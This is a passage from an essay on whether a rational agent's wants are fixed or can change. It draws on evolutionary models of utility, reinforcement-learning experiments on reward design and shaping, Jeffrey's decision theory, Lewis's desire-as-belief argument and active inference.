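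The chapter also suggests that caring about certain things makes decisions easier. Someone who dislikes abandoning a plan doesn't have to reconsider it at every step, and someone who values her habits can brush her teeth without weighing the alternatives.

A defender of the fixed-utility model can accept all this. A sum of 20 fixed values is still one utility function, and the model describes which option a person should choose, not how she finds it. These arguments are about how many ends are useful, and a person could have many ends that never change.

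### Why would an animal want food?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. An animal could want only descendants and treat food, warmth and sex as means to them. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson asked why animals aren't like this. Like others in this field, he writes as if nature chose what animals want. This is shorthand for the fact that animals vary in what they want, and those whose wants lead to more offspring become more common.

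In Robson's model, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two feeding grounds, without knowing how much food each tends to yield. More food means more offspring, but the animal has too few offspring in its lifetime to learn from them which feeding ground is better, as Robson (2001) explains in his survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. It eats far more often, so it can learn quickly if it already values food.

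Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the problem with two options:

| | Chance of one offspring | Chance of two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Option B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

An animal that tries each option once, keeps the one that produced more offspring and breaks ties at random will settle on B a third of the time. It will average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring afterwards. An animal born preferring A averages 5/3. If we ignore the trial itself, this small difference compounds over ten generations to give the animal born preferring A about twice as many descendants.

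An animal also dies before most of its descendants are born. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that organisms therefore rely on measures of success that give them feedback while they can still learn from it.

Robson compares an animal's tastes to the scores in Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead along every line of play, so it scored the pieces and the position where the search stopped. Such scores can come from a statistical analysis of thousands of finished games. An animal's liking for a food can similarly reflect how that food affected thousands of its ancestors.

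The experience of an animal's ancestors is useful only for things that stay the same. Fatty food has long been a good source of energy, but the best place to find it may change from week to week. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) shows that under certain conditions an animal can combine its ancestors' information with its own perfectly. It inherits a utility function that reflects what has stayed the same, then maximises it using what it can see around it. For example, people with compatible immune systems seem to find each other's smell pleasant, though nobody is born knowing that this compatibility benefits their children.

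Natural selection could instead have produced animals that respond automatically to each situation, with no wants at all. But the number of responses they need grows quickly. To choose correctly between any two of 100 foods, an animal would need 4,950 instructions, whereas it could make the same choices by assigning each food a value. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Jack Vromen objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. One possibility is that people rely on a collection of quick rules, each suited to one kind of problem, which together needn't amount to a utility function.

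### When it pays to enjoy eating

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that animals evolved to enjoy food, rather than to be born *believing* that it leads to offspring, because tastes evolve much more easily than knowledge. If people who like carrots a little more have more children, a taste for carrots will spread. A brain that understood everything vitamin A does for the body would take far more trial and error to evolve.

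They work out when such a taste is useful in a model with one decision. An animal comes across some food and either eats it or leaves it. If it eats, it has a probability *p* of surviving long enough to reproduce, and if it leaves the food, the probability is *q*. Both vary from one occasion to the next. The animal doesn't observe them directly, but it receives a signal about each. The model assumes that:

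- The animal uses the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, so it can't allow for some signals being less reliable than others.
- Surviving is worth 1 to it, failing is worth 0, and the act of eating is worth an extra amount *y*, which can be negative. It chooses whichever option has the higher expected utility.
- On average, the better eating looks compared with not eating, the better it really is.
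- Natural selection leads to the *y* that makes survival most likely.

Let *d* be the animal's estimate of *p* minus its estimate of *q*. It eats when *y* + *d* is more than zero, so it is undecided when *d* = −*y*. Ideally it would be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. The best *y* therefore satisfies:

average of (p − q), when d = −y, is 0

So an animal does best with no taste for eating (*y* = 0) only if, whenever the two options look equally good to it, they are equally good on average.

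In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When *p* equals that impression, *p* is 1/2 on average, which is more than 1/3, so an animal with no taste for eating leaves too much food. An animal that gets *y* from eating is undecided when *p* + *y* equals its impression of *q*. This can happen only when *p* is between 0 and 1 − *y*, so *p* is then (1 − *y*)/2 on average. The best *y* makes that average equal to the true *q* of 1/3, so *y* = 1/3.

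| Animal | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Gets nothing from eating itself | 50.0% |
| Enjoys eating (*y* = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Knows that *q* is always 1/3 | 55.6% |

The taste makes up for a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance. An animal that read its signals perfectly would gain nothing from the taste. In this model, the strength of a want depends on the mistakes it corrects, not on how important its object is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people don't need a separate want for courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it. By contrast, people can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, probably because they hardly ever have reliable information that holding off would be a good idea.

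The assumption that the animal uses one rule for every signal is too strict, as Samuelson and Swinkels admit. The argument depends on animals having fewer rules than kinds of situation. A single rule might happen to work for one value of *q* but would fail for others, so a taste could still improve the animal's choices.

### Wants that depend on what is in view

People have better information about some decisions than others. A hunter can learn whether hunting is dangerous this year, but after a run of good years, he can't tell whether a famine is coming. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that he would therefore benefit from trusting his judgement about going hunting more than his judgement about passing up a steak.

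A fixed liking for steak can't achieve both, but his wants can also depend on what is in front of him. In another of their examples, the best design gives him 1/8 for eating a steak, wherever he gets it, and −1/4 for not eating one he can see. When he is deciding whether to hunt, his incentive to get a steak is only 1/8. With a steak on the table, his incentive to eat it is 3/8, because he also avoids the −1/4.

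This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner. They are happy with no cashews in sight, but unhappy if they have to look at them without eating any. In the model, a person's utility function includes what she can see, and it stays the same when the bowl comes out, although someone watching might think her values had changed.

Samuelson and Swinkels also suggest why some wants should ignore experience. In their example, each visit to a swamp carries a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite, and visitors who aren't bitten notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest sick. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but nearly everyone who tries it learns to stop. Someone who visited the swamp 1,000 times would have a 37% chance of surviving, and would then have learned only that it seemed safe. Natural selection should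 therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when people think they have good information that a swamp is safe, while leaving them freer to experiment with mushrooms.

If this is right, we should expect people to have both fixed and changeable wants. A want can safely change with experience only if the experience is informative and survivable. Daniel's walks meet both conditions, since he could try the hill for a month and stop if he hated it.

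### A computer search for the best reward

Samuelson and Swinkels's animal makes one decision and learns nothing from it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied a simulated animal that learns throughout its life. The animal learned from a reward, in the technical sense of the previous section, but they judged how well it did by a separate, outside measure. They then searched for the reward that led to the best score on that measure.

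Their animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating satisfies the animal's hunger for one step, and the outside measure counts the steps when it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to this score, but a thirsty animal can't eat. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The animal learns by updating value estimates, much as Mina learned which positions to like.

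The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The obvious choice is to reward the animal for not being hungry, but many other rewards led to more eating over a lifetime. This is the best one they found:

| | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column matters less, because the animal is almost always hungry. When it is hungry, being thirsty as well lowers its reward by another 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had some penalty of this kind. But the penalty had to be about the right size, because an animal that minded thirst too much kept drinking and didn't eat enough.

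An animal rewarded only for eating could learn, given unlimited time, that water makes eating possible. But its life is limited, and it has to find water, find food and learn a route between them. If it also dislikes thirst, it gets useful feedback before it has worked out the connection between water and eating.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a useful want brought an animal no food for half of its life. The food was in boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat at once, before the prey inside escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. As a result, the animal spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and it was ready when food appeared.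 An observer might well have said that it was playing with the boxes for the sake of playing.

The researchers conclude that there is no sharp line between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it for its biological benefit, because some rewards are only more directly connected to biological success than others. But this conclusion is about where rewards come from. A person may still want one thing as an end and another as a means, even if the origins of the two wants differ only by degree.

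In both experiments, the reward captures what every life has in common, such as the importance of water, and stays the same from birth to death. The animal's value estimates change to reflect the particulars of its own life, such as which corner the water is in. So these experiments support a mind with many fixed ends and changing estimates, rather than one whose ends change.

### Internal rewards that change

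In 2010, Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an internal reward different from the outside measure helps because the learner is limited. A learner that could plan perfectly would do best with the outside measure as its reward, but one that can look only a few steps ahead may do better with a different reward. The same team's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* adjusted the reward during the learner's life, in small steps that seemed to improve its performance on the outside measure.

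Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh extended the idea to neural networks in 2018. Their program repeatedly changed its behaviour to increase the sum of the game's score and an internal reward, then changed the internal reward so that the new behaviour would earn a higher game score. It did better than an ordinary program on most of the video games and simulated robots they tried.

In the 2020 paper *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues trained an internal reward over many simulated lives. The reward a learner received could depend on everything that had happened to it so far, so two learners that started out the same could come to be rewarded for different things. This is closer to a value that changes with experience than anything in the earlier experiments. But the rule for turning experience into reward was the same in every life, and the researchers trained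 it to raise an outside score.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Oh, Singh and colleagues went beyond rewards and described a system that discovered its own learning rule from the experience of many simulated learners. On a standard set of Atari games, the rule outperformed those designed by people. Like the earlier work, this shows that a process judged by an outside score can produce a learner that does well on that score, but it is little evidence of how people acquire their wants.

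The brain can't distinguish very small differences in value, and Robson and Robalino argue that utility should therefore adapt to a person's circumstances. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) model this process in *Adaptive Utility*. Suppose Daniel can distinguish only ten levels of enjoyment, and his possible mornings are worth anything from 0 to 100. Each level covers ten points, so mornings worth 51 and 54 feel the same to him. If all his recent mornings have been worth between 40 and 60, he would do better to use his ten levels on that range. Each level would then cover two points, and he could tell the two mornings apart.

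A morning worth 60 would now feel as good as one worth 100 used to. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino's model therefore predicts the "hedonic treadmill", in which people get used to improvements and enjoy them less. Experience changes the felt value of Daniel's mornings but not his preferences among them. He still ranks them in the same order and is just better at noticing small differences.

### Added rewards that cancel

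Giving a learner extra rewards can go wrong. A 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discusses a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it got a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away from it.

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. This is potential-based shaping, the technique that Dayan later used to explain liking. The extra reward for each step is again the change in φ, a number called the situation's potential. If we ignore discounting, a path through situations 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* earns this much extra:

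extra reward = (φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + … + (φₙ − φₙ₋₁)

= φₙ − φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If every path ends at a potential of 0, the total extra reward is −φ₀ whatever the learner does, and adding the same amount to every option can't change which is best. With a discount factor *g*, the extra reward for each step is gφ(s′) − φ(s), and the terms cancel in the same way.

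Suppose that a Go position with good shape has a potential of 0.4, and that the start and end of the game have a potential of 0. If Mina reaches good shape, her potential goes from 0 to 0.4 and back to 0. She gains 0.4 when she makes the shape, loses 0.4 when the game ends, and gets nothing extra overall. Now compare this with a bonus of 0.4 that she keeps. She can follow a graceful plan with a 40% chance of winning or a clumsy one with a 70% chance, and a win is worth 1:

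| Plan | Winning only | With the potential | With a bonus she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Clumsy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Mina should still choose the clumsy plan with the potential, but with the bonus she should give up a good chance of winning for the sake of good shape. The bonus makes good shape a further end, like the *r* in de Font-Reaulx's formula, while the potential works more like a hint.

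Hints help only players who can't see to the end of the game. A perfect reasoner would take the later loss of 0.4 into account from the start and play as before. But if Mina looks only one move ahead, she will see the gain and not the loss, so the hint will affect what she does. If the potential of each position were its true chance of winning with perfect play, looking one move ahead would be enough to choose the best move.

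In Singh's experiment, the animal's dislike of thirst takes away an extra 0.04 points for every step on which it is both hungry and thirsty, or 4 points over 100 such steps. A hint based on a potential would instead reward the animal once for quenching its thirst and take the reward away when the thirst came back. Without a potential, behaviour that is ideal by the animal's reward may not be ideal by the outside measure. The dislike of thirst still led to more eating, because an animal with a limited life never reaches ideal behaviour by either standard.

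So a limited mind can sometimes do better with a real extra end, even one that would mislead a perfect reasoner. The experiment didn't include potential-based rewards, so we don't know whether a hint would have worked less well. If hints work just as well, the case for having many ends is weaker.

### Whose standard is it?

All these models use a further standard, such as offspring or the amount of food eaten, to evaluate a creature's wants. They explain how wanting other things as ends could be useful by that standard, but the creature may not care about the standard itself.

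Reproduction is the clearest case. Rayo and Robson observe that people readily give up expected offspring to get more of other things, and that birth rates fell as incomes rose. Their model allows for this because the simplest utility function that leads an animal to the best choices adds a term for offspring to a separate term for what the animal does, such as eating, so the animal would trade some offspring for food. A defender of the fixed-utility model therefore can't say that reproduction is the single fixed end behind all of a person's wants, even if they all evolved because they led to more children.

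Samuelson and Swinkels treat strong feelings as evidence of what worked in the past. A pregnant woman who craves a certain food, or feels disgusted by one, has some reason to trust the feeling even if she can't explain it. But she should ignore a desire to put on 20 pounds before winter, because famine is now much less likely. They add that people may understand why they have a desire and still not share the goal it served. For example, someone who enjoys sex doesn't have to conclude that more of it would be good for her.

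By contrast, Mina does want to win. If a program shows her that a shape she loves tends to lose, that result counts against her taste by a standard she accepts. Frankfurt and Schmidtz likewise relied on a standard many people share when they argued that final ends are useful because they give people something to live for.

Daniel has no such reason to judge his walks by how many children they lead to. He might read that people enjoy climbing hills because their ancestors could spot game from the top. The theory could be true, and it could explain why he and his neighbours all like a view, but it would give him no reason to stay at home just because he isn't hunting and there may be no game.

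## Can wants be revised by the same rules as beliefs?

The fixed-utility model separates a mind's goals from its beliefs. Wei Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, asked why minds should divide in this way. People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong and that values can't, or not to the same degree. To show why the distinction matters, Wei Dai cited the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a machine that would act on an idealised version of humanity's wishes. The machine would correct people's wrong beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. If the division is only one of several ways to describe the same person, it is hard to see why values should get this protection.

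### Two probability functions

There is at least one other way to describe the same person. Wei Dai credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that any preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit two probability functions. Suppose Joan thinks she is equally likely to walk or go to the cinema on Saturday, with a 60% chance of rain if she walks. Her utilities are the ones she had before her month of walking.

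| | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry walk | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Wet walk | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cinema | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |

The shares in the last column add up to 1, so they have the form of a second probability function. We can now find Joan's preference without the utilities. Walking has a share of 0.4 and a probability of 0.5, a ratio of 0.8, while the cinema's ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Joan prefers the option with the higher ratio. Multiplying each ratio by the total of 5 gives back the expected utilities of 4 and 6.

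We can also replace Joan's probabilities with the average of the first and last columns, which gives 0.3 for a dry walk, 0.15 for a wet one and 0.55 for the cinema. The ratios become 0.89 for walking and 1.09 for the cinema, so she still prefers the cinema, and every other comparison from the table is also unchanged. But someone who took the new column for her beliefs would conclude that she expects rain on only a third of her walks.

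In the comments, Wei Dai offered a tentative reason for using the familiar description, with a probability function and a utility function. When Joan sees a dark cloud, she has to revise only the probability function, whereas with two probability functions she has to revise both. He also suggested that natural selection may have pushed differences between people into their utilities, because two people who start from the same probabilities can tell each other their conclusions without going through all the evidence.

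Those reasons are about convenience, and they don't show whether brains work this way. Some of the commenters argued about a dog that is prodded with a hot poker right after it barks. One side said the dog now values barking less, while the other said it values freedom from pain as much as ever and has merely learned that barking leads to pain. But the dog's brain might only weaken the connections that set off a bark, and it is unclear whether a weaker connection is a new belief or a new value.

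### Jeffrey's theory

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated belief and desire more alike than von Neumann, Morgenstern or Savage had. Both attitudes apply to propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as "Joan walks on Saturday". A person gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is how good she would expect things to be if it were true:

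V(A) = P(S₁ given A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ given A) × V(A and S₂) + …

The S's are different ways things could be, exactly one of which is true. For Joan's walk, they can be rain and no rain. The formula then gives the familiar 7 when she thinks the chance of rain is 30%, and 4 when she thinks it is 60%. So a desirability changes whenever the relevant beliefs change.

Wants can be revised in two ways, which Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, illustrates with lunch at a friend's house. The friend serves either takeaway pizza, which Bradley likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. When his wife reminds him that it was lasagne last time, he becomes certain that it will be pizza this time, so an invitation looks more attractive. In the other case, the friend may set the table outside. Bradley has hay fever and hopes to eat inside, but when he learns that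 the pollen count is low, he hopes to eat outside. The low count makes eating outside better without changing how likely the friend is to set the table there.

Jeffrey's desirabilities measure how welcome a piece of news would be. Something a person already knows is not news, so its desirability is 0. Suppose Daniel is waiting for the result of a heart scan, and a clear result is 100 units more desirable to him than a bad one.

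| Chance of a clear scan | Desirability of a clear scan | Desirability of a bad scan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | −50 |
| 90% | 10 | −90 |
| 99% | 1 | −99 |

In each row, the two desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities, average to 0. As Daniel grows more confident, good news is worth less to him and bad news would be worse. Jeffrey concluded that people can't desire what they are sure is already true. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they don't yet have.

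Daniel's values haven't changed, though, because the gap between the two results is 100 in every row. Only the zero point has moved. Jeffrey's desirabilities change more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do, but much of that change is just a shift in the zero point, which leaves the person's values the same.

### No worlds to carry the numbers

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory, and his version makes a more radical change. It assumes that we can always make a proposition more specific. For example, we can add to "Joan walks in the rain" that the wind is behind her, then that she is whistling, and so on without ever reaching a complete description of the world. The fixed-utility model usually starts by giving each complete outcome a permanent number and then takes averages, but Bolker's version has no complete outcomes to number.

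Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, builds on this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, in which a rational agent has beliefs about possible physical configurations of the universe and a utility function that computes a number from each one. If such an agent cares about beauty, the function has to identify beauty from a list of particles. Demski prefers to start with whatever the agent can think about. Tables and chairs can then be as basic as quarks, and the agent needs to evaluate only the events it considers, not whole universes.

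His main example is a button. You get 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. A program that reads through the history of the world can stop and output 10 when it reaches the day you press the button. But if you never press it, the program keeps reading forever and never outputs −10, so this utility function isn't computable. An agent can still work with expected values. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that you will never press the button, a 25% chance that you will press it on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on, halving each time. The situation is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 to you. After one day without pressing, the chance that you ever will has fallen to a third, and the situation is worth about −3.3. After two days, the chance is a fifth and the value is −6. You can keep revising the value without evaluating a complete history.

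Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. He thinks something like that could be true of neurons. He would go further than Jeffrey and Bolker by letting an agent revise its expectations however it likes, so long as nobody can too easily exploit those expectations with a set of bets.

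A reviewer of the post agreed that it is a mistake to define what people care about in terms of particles, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution. They don't specify a language for the propositions or explain how observations should change desirabilities. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute. The button is indeed a strange case for human goals, and the more useful part of Demski's argument is that Joan can have a settled view of wet walks without having a view of every world that contains one.

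How much of the fixed-utility model survives? The averaging rule does, and so does the single scale on which Joan compares everything. Bradley also gives a rule for learning that treats beliefs and desires in parallel. If Joan learns that A is true, she revises her probabilities by conditioning, as before, and her desirability for any X becomes:

new V(X) = V(A and X) − V(A)

Suppose the news of a sunny picnic would be worth 9 to her, and the news of sun alone would be worth 4. Once she knows it will be sunny, the picnic is worth 9 − 4 = 5.

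This rule keeps more of the fixed-utility model than it may seem to. After Joan learns A, the difference in desirability between X and Y is V(A and X) − V(A and Y), and she already had both of those desirabilities before she learned A. So any preference she reaches by learning is one she already had about more detailed propositions. If her month in the rain only taught her things, she must have preferred all along that, after such a month, she take a wet walk rather than go to the cinema. This claim is no more believable here than in the earlier version that used worlds.

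### Changes that start with a desire

The learning rule covers only the effect of *what* a person learns, but Bradley points out that how she learns it can also change her attitudes. Someone who discovers the consequences of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, or finds out that there is a snake in the house by standing on it, will probably change her attitudes in ways that don't follow from the information. The same may be true of someone who learns from a month of wet walks.

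Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, therefore compares the learning rule with two more general ones. In one of them, the evidence may be uncertain and a person's prior beliefs can change too, but her fundamental desires can't. In the other, called generalised conditioning, those desires can change as well. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, works out what this last rule implies when only desires change. We divide the possibilities into A₁, A₂ and so on, and note how the person's desirability for each has shifted. Then for any other proposition X:

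new V(X) = old V(X) + [shift in A₁] × P(A₁ given X) + [shift in A₂] × P(A₂ given X) + …

Joan has a 20% chance of getting a wet walk this Saturday (A₁) and an 80% chance of not getting one (A₂). On Jeffrey's scale, where no news is worth 0, A₁ used to be worth −4 to her and A₂ was worth 1. After her month on the hills, A₁ is worth 4 and A₂ is worth −1, because she would now be sorry to miss a wet walk. The value of A₁ has shifted by 8 and the value of A₂ by −2.

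Suppose Joan hears that her cousin is coming to stay. He goes out in all weathers and drags her along, so if he comes, the chance of a wet walk is 50%. His visit used to be worth −1 to her, and is now worth −1 + 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. She looks forward to it now because she feels differently about rain, though she has learned nothing new about her cousin.

The calculation assumes that Joan's preferences *within* each possibility have stayed the same. Given that she gets a wet walk, she must want her cousin's company as much as she did before. But if part of what she came to love was having the hills to herself, we should have treated wet walks alone and wet walks with somebody else as separate possibilities. To apply the rule correctly, we have to know exactly which of her desires changed.

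Grüne-Yanoff thinks the rule also leaves out something that people need. In his example, a person prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent, she must change at least one other preference, and there are three orders she could adopt:

| New order | Old preferences she also has to reverse |
|---|---|
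| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Bangladeshi over Chinese |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Bangladeshi |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | Both |

Bradley's rule doesn't determine which she should choose. Grüne-Yanoff favours a model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which people change as few preferences as they can. That eliminates the last order, and the model settles the choice between the other two if the person marks one of her old preferences as one to give up last. His reasons are practical. Changing preferences takes effort, and frequent changes make it hard to plan. An old preference may also come from good reasoning the person has forgotten.

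These are sensible reasons not to change more than necessary, but neither model explains why the person started to prefer Chinese food. Grüne-Yanoff notes that for any two states of mind, before and after, some way of dividing up the possibilities makes Bradley's rule fit. The rule therefore permits any change of taste. Once her taste has changed, the rule helps Joan bring her other attitudes into line.

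### Is a want a belief about what is good?

One way to bring wants under the rules for belief is to say that a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Revising the belief would then revise the want. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and again in a 1996 sequel, that wants can't be tied to beliefs in this way. He was defending Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a separate desire.

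The simplest form of his argument uses a desirability scale from 0 to 1. Let A be that Daniel walks tomorrow and G be that it would be good if he did. The thesis is that V(A) = P(G), and Lewis adds the assumption that V(A) stays the same if Daniel learns that A is true. The thesis has to hold after he learns this as well as before, so:

P(G) = V(A) = V(A) after learning A = P(G given A)

In other words, whether Daniel walks and whether it would be good must be probabilistically independent. Suppose they are, with a 50% chance that he walks and a 60% chance that it would be good:

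| | Good | Not good |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel walks | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| He doesn't | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Then someone he trusts tells him, "Either you'll walk, or it would be good if you did." This rules out only the bottom right box. The other three add up to 0.8, so the probability that walking would be good rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. But the probability that it would be good *given that he walks* is still 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The two are no longer independent, so he can't satisfy the thesis both before and after an ordinary Bayesian update.

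Philosophers have found several ways to avoid Lewis's result. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested in 1997 that a defender of the thesis should use causal decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what it would bring about. In Lewis's equation, the value of Daniel's walk depends instead on how welcome the news of it would be. In 2004 Hájek and Philip Pettit proposed that the meaning of "good" could depend on the speaker's state of mind, much as the meaning of "here" depends on the speaker's location. G would then become a different proposition when Daniel's beliefs change, but Lewis's proof requires it to stay the same.

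Stefánsson and Bradley reject Lewis's added assumption. In Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used, a proposition's desirability moves to the neutral point as the person becomes certain of it, as with Daniel's clear scan. So learning A usually does change V(A).

Lewis defended the assumption by considering possibilities so detailed that they include the truth about what is good. If pain were the only good thing, and everyone were about to suffer for ever, then that would be good by hypothesis, whatever we actually think of pain. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that this defence requires propositions that evaluate themselves, of the form "such and such is the case, and it is good that this whole proposition is true". Someone can accept that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting anything so peculiar. Bradley and Christian List had already shown in 2009 how to do without the assumption. They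 describe each possibility by a pair, in which one part gives the facts and the other says which facts are good. Statements about goodness then apply only to facts, never to other statements about goodness, and the thesis is consistent.

Even so, Stefánsson and Bradley think the simple thesis is false. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off your boat. You are 95% sure that saving Ann would be good, and just as sure about Bob. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one, so the thesis would require you to be 190% sure that saving both would be good. They argue that this example also defeats the version that uses causal decision theory. The obvious repair is to let goodness come in degrees. A rational person would then want a thing as much as she *expects* it to be good. If she thinks it equally likely to be good to degree 4 or degree 8, she wants it to degree 6. They show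 that this is compatible with Jeffrey's theory if the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

This proviso matters to defenders of fixed ends, who want to say that Joan always wanted whatever is good and only corrected her opinion of wet walks. To correct an opinion, she must give a better answer to the same question. If the meaning of "good" changes as she does, she was answering different questions on Monday and Friday, just as two people who each say "I'm hungry" are making different claims. Defenders can avoid this problem by insisting on a fixed standard of goodness, but they then need another way to reconcile that standard with the decision theory.

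The thesis is also about what rationality requires. It can't describe how wants work in general, because people often want a cigarette they are sure is bad for them.

### Preferences as predictions

The person who answered the comment about elegant Go moves was thinking of a different theory, active inference, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It is one of the predictive processing theories, in which the brain does everything by predicting what it will sense and reducing its errors. In *Preferences need inferences*, Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors (2021) explain that predictive processing has no conventional concept of rewards, goals or values, and gives up the sharp division between beliefs and desires.

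Active inference replaces goals with a special kind of expectation. If Joan's brain assigns a very high probability to being warm and she is cold, there is a prediction error. She can remove it by revising the expectation or by putting on a coat. If the expectation is hard to revise, she will put on the coat, and to an observer she will seem to want to be warm. A preference for tea over coffee is likewise a matter of probabilities, such as 0.75 that she will find herself drinking tea and 0.25 that she will find herself drinking coffee.

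When she chooses between plans, she considers what each would lead her to observe:

worth of a plan = average log of the preferences for what she will observe + information she expects to gain

With base-2 logs, tea scores −0.415 and coffee −2. If one café gives her tea nine times out of ten and another once in ten, the first scores 0.9 × (−0.415) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.57 and the second −1.84, so she goes to the first. The formula also includes curiosity, by adding the information she expects to gain, measured in bits. One bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the second café is in a part of town she has never seen, and she expects the trip to teach her 1.5 bits, its score rises to −0.34 and she goes there instead.

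So far this differs less from the fixed-utility model than it sounds. The log of a preference serves as a utility, and we could turn any list of utilities into preferences of this kind. If Joan's preferences never changed, she would be maximising a fixed utility function plus a bonus for gaining information.

The theory departs from the model when preferences are learned, usually by counting. Joan starts with imaginary counts of one tea and one coffee, (1, 1), so her preference for tea is 0.5. After she has eight teas and two coffees, her counts are (9, 3) and her preference for tea is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. A Bayesian would use exactly this rule to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads, so here a want updates with experience just as a belief does.

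Wants that grow by counting become harder to change with age. From (9, 3), six coffees in a row would bring Joan back to 0.5, but from (90, 30) it would take sixty. In a reinforcement learner with a constant learning rate, each unrewarded trial reduces a value by the same fraction, however long the learner has had it. Counting may be the better model of a taste held since childhood.

Noor Sajid and colleagues tried this kind of learning in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021). They simulated agents that received no rewards and learned which situations to prefer by counting how often they encountered them. One test environment was Frozen Lake, a standard grid world in which a player crosses ice with holes in it. When the environment stayed the same, the agents developed confident preferences and acted to satisfy them. When it kept changing, their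 preferences stayed uncertain and they continued to explore. So a learner can acquire something that looks like a goal without being given one, but the goal may not be worth having, because the counts measure only how frequent a situation is, not how good it is.

### Would such a creature like whatever it met?

If preferences come from counting how often things happen, a person would come to want anything that happened to her often enough. For example, a prisoner would come to like bad prison food, and someone with a bad back would come to like the pain.

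Choice makes the difficulty worse because a person's preferences affect what they experience next. Suppose Joan picks tea each time with a probability equal to her current preference for it. If she starts from (1, 1), every possible number of teas in ten drinks is equally likely. She has a 1 in 11 chance of eight teas and two coffees, and the same chance of two teas and eight coffees. Either way, she ends up with a clear favourite purely through drift, because it reflects the luck of the first few cups and nothing about tea, coffee or herself.

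One reply is that experience can't change some preferences. If evolution has fixed our expectations of being warm, fed and uninjured, we won't come to welcome backache however long it lasts. This is plausible, and it fits Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that experience should not change some wants. But it brings back fixed goals, at least for the body, and it doesn't explain how we choose between tea and coffee, or between Go and chess.

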